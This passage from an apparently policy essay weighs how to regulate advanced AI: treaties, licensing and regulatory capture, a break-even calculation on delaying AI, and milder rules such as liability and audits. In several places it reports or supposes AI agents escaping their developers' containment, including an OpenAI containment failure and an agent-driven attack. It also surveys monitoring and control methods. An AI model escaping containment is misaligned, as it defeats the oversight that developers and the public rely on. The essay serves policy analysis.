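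Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Officials would have a reasonable chance of enforcing one at the start of the supply chain, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett warns that enforcement gets much harder after someone has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model, and no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Countries would therefore need to have a treaty in place before anyone trains such a model.

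National rules can still be useful. A country can require its own developers to contain their agents properly, whatever other countries do, and its citizens will be safer from those agents. But a national cap meant to keep superintelligence from existing anywhere achieves little if another country builds it a few months later.

### Who gains from a license?

The worry about regulatory capture is much older than AI. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. For example, between 1950 and 1974 the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none.

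The Civil Aeronautics Board judged whether the public needed another airline, as well as whether the applicant was fit to run one. Congress began to dismantle the board's powers in 1978 but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's safety checks. An AI agency should likewise decide only whether a model is dangerous, not whether the market needs it.

Even a license meant only to ensure safety favors big companies if it costs everyone the same. An approval that costs $20 million adds 4 percent to the cost of developing a $500 million model, but doubles the cost of a $20 million one. A high threshold exempts smaller developers, at least until the government lowers it to keep up with better training methods. The government could then pay for the tests itself or charge developers according to their revenue.

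A ban on open weights would do more to protect incumbents. Stout argues that it would give a few American companies a legally protected market and weaken their incentive to stop rivals from copying their models through fake accounts. But leaving the market alone does not guarantee competition either. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma observe in *Unbundling AI Openness* (2026) that technology giants can use openness itself to entrench their power.

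Favoritism is a related risk, and the June order showed how much discretion officials have without a public standard. Published tests reduce that discretion but probably can't eliminate it. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of AI risk is so immature, but still prefers letting the government block models to letting companies judge their own. That preference is reasonable only if a court can review the agency's decisions, because an official with a grudge may write much the same letter as one with a real concern.

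### The cost of waiting

If AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean that people die whom it could have saved. A calculation shows how large the benefit of a delay must be to make up for those deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Assume, very generously, that advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. Let N be the number of people alive now, D the number who die during a one-year delay, p the chance that AI kills everyone if it arrives without the delay, and Δ the amount by which the delay reduces that chance.

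Without the delay, the expected number of survivors is (1 − p) × N. With it, the number is (1 − p + Δ) × (N − D). The two are equal when

Δ = (1 − p) × D ÷ (N − D).

For a small p, this is about 60 million ÷ 8.14 billion, or 0.7 percent. A one-year delay therefore breaks even for people now alive if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by about 0.7 percentage points.

Whether a year of safety work could achieve that depends heavily on the size of the initial risk. The work would have to remove almost three-quarters of a 1 percent risk, but only about 3 percent of a 20 percent risk, lowering it to 19.4 percent. People who disagree about delay often disagree about this initial figure, which nobody knows how to measure.

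The assumptions mostly overstate the harm of delay. New treatments need trials and factories, so no AI would end all deaths at once. If it prevented one death in ten, the break-even point would be about 0.07 points. Counting future generations would also lower the break-even point, because they lose everything if humanity dies out. But the calculation understates the harm of delay by ignoring the pain and poverty that AI might relieve and the other disasters it might help prevent. It also assumes that the rule delays the danger and the cures equally, when a badly designed cap could delay medical research for a year and dangerous models for only a few days.

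The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many of these risks widely known, counts years of life instead of deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, would then lengthen the average life if the chance x of killing everyone satisfied

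(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to one in three. The result also counts more against a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, than against a delay.

When Bostrom lets people choose the launch date, the best delay is usually short or zero if the risk is low, and a few years if it is high. Waiting helps most when safety research progresses fairly slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if the research is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. If the risk is extremely high and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

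Bostrom's model overestimates deaths in the first years of a delay because it gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. The actual rate is about 1 in 137, since most people are not old. Correcting this would favor somewhat longer delays.

The paper recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. This favors a license to deploy over an early cap on training. But the pause works only if the developer can keep the system contained during it. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July.

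Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may discredit later warnings. Development may move to the military if it is exempt, with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance abruptly when it ends.

In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a full judgment would also have to consider other factors, such as the effect on future generations. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he belongs to the older half of humanity that Bostrom expects to gain most from faster AI development, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

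### Milder rules

| Rule | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm that victims can trace and companies can pay for | Comes after the damage |
| Disclosure | Hidden risks and misleading claims | A company can admit a danger and carry on |
| Audits | Poor containment and careless testing | Weak unless someone can order a stop |
| Security and access rules | Theft, distillation and misuse through accounts | No control over published weights |
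| Duties on large companies | Risky research and internal use | Misses small developers |

Each of these rules restricts people less than a cap does, and some would prevent particular harms better. For example, a duty to isolate experimental agents would have directly addressed the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, which a license limited to public release would not have covered.

Liability is already getting stricter in Europe. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write into national law a directive that treats AI systems as products and makes developers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Strict liability gives a developer a financial reason to test a medical chatbot thoroughly, but it can't compensate anyone for an epidemic that kills millions.

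Auditing can prevent harm rather than compensate people for it afterward. Amodei wants frontier companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Lifland agrees. These evaluators could check how a company contains its agents without deciding what any model may say, which would avoid many free-speech problems. They would still need a way to get a dangerous experiment stopped.

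Stout would focus on the companies that give people access to models, because they can see suspicious payments and patterns of requests before any regulator can. The tools for this are fairly mature. *Beyond Training* reviews twenty ways to monitor or control models in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already sell. But these methods work only if the provider cooperates and the user is not too skilled, and none is adequate against a determined government.

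For open-weight models, Nobel and colleagues recommend treating the parts of an AI system separately. A developer could let researchers inspect its training data and code while keeping the weights private. The public would get some of the benefits of openness, such as independent scrutiny, but nobody could run a private copy.

None of these milder rules fully replaces a license when the danger comes from publishing weights that would help someone kill thousands of people. Suing the developer would not retrieve the published weights, and an audit without the power to block publication could identify the danger but not prevent it. There is a strong case that a release test is necessary for such models, provided it covers only the few with these abilities. The case for limiting development is similar if a model could escape its developer before release, but the government would first have to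 show that better containment was not enough.

Governments could replace some compute thresholds with duties on companies. In 2025 Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies, with research spending as one possible trigger. SB 27, the California bill that would limit research compute, partly follows this approach by covering only developers with very high research spending. A spending threshold does not go out of date just because training becomes more efficient, and it covers a company's internal use of its models. It would miss a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply, and falling training costs make such a team more likely every year.
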